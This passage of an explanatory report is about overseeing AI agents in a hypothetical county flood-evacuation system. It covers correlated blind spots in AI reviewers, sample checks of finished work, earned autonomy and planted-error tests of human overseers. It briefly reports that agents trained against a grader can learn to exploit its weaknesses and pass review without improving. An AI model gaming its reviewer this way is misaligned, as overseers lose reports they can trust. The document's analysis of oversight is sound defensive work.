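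A reviewer from the same model family as the agent also tends to have the same blind spots, because its developer trained both on much the same data and rewarded them for much the same behaviour. Suppose the planner's checker and a second reviewer each miss 30 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of errors. If they always miss the same errors, together they still miss 30 percent, so the second review adds nothing.

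Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether adding a different model as a reviewer helps find errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all of them. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by a model from another company found 56.7 percent.

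The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different model. A small, cheap model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing itself. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors. The study has one author, who had to discard one set of earlier reviews because its origin was uncertain.

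Better models may not solve this, since more accurate models share more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that as errors get harder to spot, people are likely to rely more on AI reviewers, just when the reviewers are more likely to share those errors. The agents that believed in the 93-person list came from several companies.

The county could give the reviewer a written list of what every plan must achieve, along with information the planner lacks, such as images from the camera on the bridge. It should also ask the supplier to keep the reviewer's verdicts out of the agents' training. Reid and colleagues warn that agents trained against a grader can learn to exploit its weaknesses, so their work could pass review more often without getting better.

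With this arrangement, no person checks the 52 recommendations that the officer does not receive. She sees only the cases that the machines treated as difficult, so she misses any wrong recommendations in the cases they treated as easy.

### Sampling finished work

The next morning, another officer could check a random sample of those 52 from each hour's log. He would have no deadline and would know how high the water rose. He could use the results to correct the limits, the sorting or the reviewers.

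If 1 percent of the recommendations are wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^n

For the sample to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one error, 0.99^n must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1. The officer therefore has to check 299 recommendations, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes each. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, he would have to check 2,995.

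Those figures assume that he recognises every error he examines. If he notices only half, he needs 598. People can also misjudge how well they check finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered plausible work with a hidden defect, and they were often highly confident when they missed the defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. The officer should therefore compare each recommendation with the gauges, road logs and phone records, not just reread it.

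Errors also cluster. One broken gauge can spoil forty forecasts in one night and none for the rest of the year, so a sample spread over twelve months could easily miss that night. The county should check a larger share of forecasts when rain is heavy or sensors fail.

Reid and colleagues also suggest having reviewers reconstruct a finished piece of work from its logs. The reviewers say what happened, what evidence the agents used and where a person could have stepped in. Their accuracy and speed show whether people can still follow what the agents do.

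Checking samples helps improve later decisions, but it comes too late to correct the one being checked. By the time an officer finds the farm track in the log, the buses have already driven down it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore considers review after the event insufficient on its own for irreversible actions, where it would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or basic rights.

### Autonomy that agents earn

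The Singapore document recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, so that their autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

US Army Cyber Command is trying a version of this on the agents it builds for its people's jobs. According to TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*, an agent needs Job Qualification Readiness approval before it joins a supervised mission. Staff retrain agents when necessary, MeriTalk reported. A governance board then decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised, according to Ceder. In October 2026, however, the command still described all the work as human-in-the-loop.

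The press accounts do not give the error rate an agent must reach, or the conditions under which the board would withdraw its permission. General Eubank, the commander, told reporters that the command has "got to determine risk acceptance" for agents, Breaking Defense reported. The figures the Army publishes are hard to use for such a decision. A prototype of one of the command's tools had an 87 percent success rate in detecting malicious activity, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, and the command then began a 12-month pilot. A board would also need to know how many harmless events the tool had flagged.

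Success at hard tasks does not guarantee success at easy ones. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants the military to qualify agents on real missions and draws on test results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In all six attempts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but it failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A board would therefore have to qualify an agent for each kind of task separately.

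By the sampling formula, the board needs 299 checked tasks without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that an agent's error rate on one kind of task is below 1 percent. If it finds one mistake, it needs 473 tasks in total. Retraining changes the agent, so the earlier record is weaker evidence about the new version, and a cautious board would start counting again.

The county's shelter agent could meet that standard for reserving beds within a few months. For evacuation orders, the planner would need 30 years to reach the 299 orders required to meet it if the county evacuated ten districts a year. Replaying old floods would add cases, but would test the planner only on surprises that occurred in those floods. Earned autonomy therefore suits frequent, routine tasks, and the county has little reason to stop requiring human approval for the rare ones that matter most.

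### Testing and supporting the overseer

The officer still has to judge the cases that reach her, and the county can plant errors to test whether she catches them. On a quiet night, the software might insert a plan that sends residents to a school that closed last year. If she approves the plan, the software blocks it and notifies her. Reid and colleagues recommend testing overseers like this, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of duty or retraining.

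If an overseer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her measured detection rate is 60 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent. The test may also overstate her usual detection rate, because planting errors makes them more common, and people find more errors when errors are common. That increase in detection is useful in itself, but planted errors take up time during a real flood, and a test on a quiet night shows little about how she copes with a queue. Reid and colleagues propose giving overseers past cases at the normal working pace and comparing what they catch with what a careful, unhurried review finds.

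Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Once catching planted errors becomes a target, officers may learn to recognise those errors and overlook other kinds.

Deliberate friction makes people think before they can approve. Mitchell and colleagues propose having people record their own view first and, at high-stakes moments, answer short questions such as which assumption the approval rests on. An officer who has to type "the upstream gauge is right" may decide to check the gauge. If the question adds a minute to a five-minute review, she can review 10 recommendations an hour instead of 12. When more arrive than she can review, she must catch at least 60 percent of the errors in those she reviews, up from 50 percent, to catch as many as before. People may also dislike the extra work. Mitchell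 and colleagues cite early evidence that users can prefer systems that leave them relying too much on the AI.

Breaks and rotation help with fatigue, even if the officer does not notice that she is tired. Regular practice without the agents helps officers keep their skills. The county could have each officer draft one evacuation plan a month by hand, and Reid and colleagues suggest keeping some real decisions for people for the same reason. Much of this advice comes from research on other kinds of automation, and all of it takes staff time. After a handover, the new officer also has to work out what each agent is doing, so the county should change shifts well before the river peaks.
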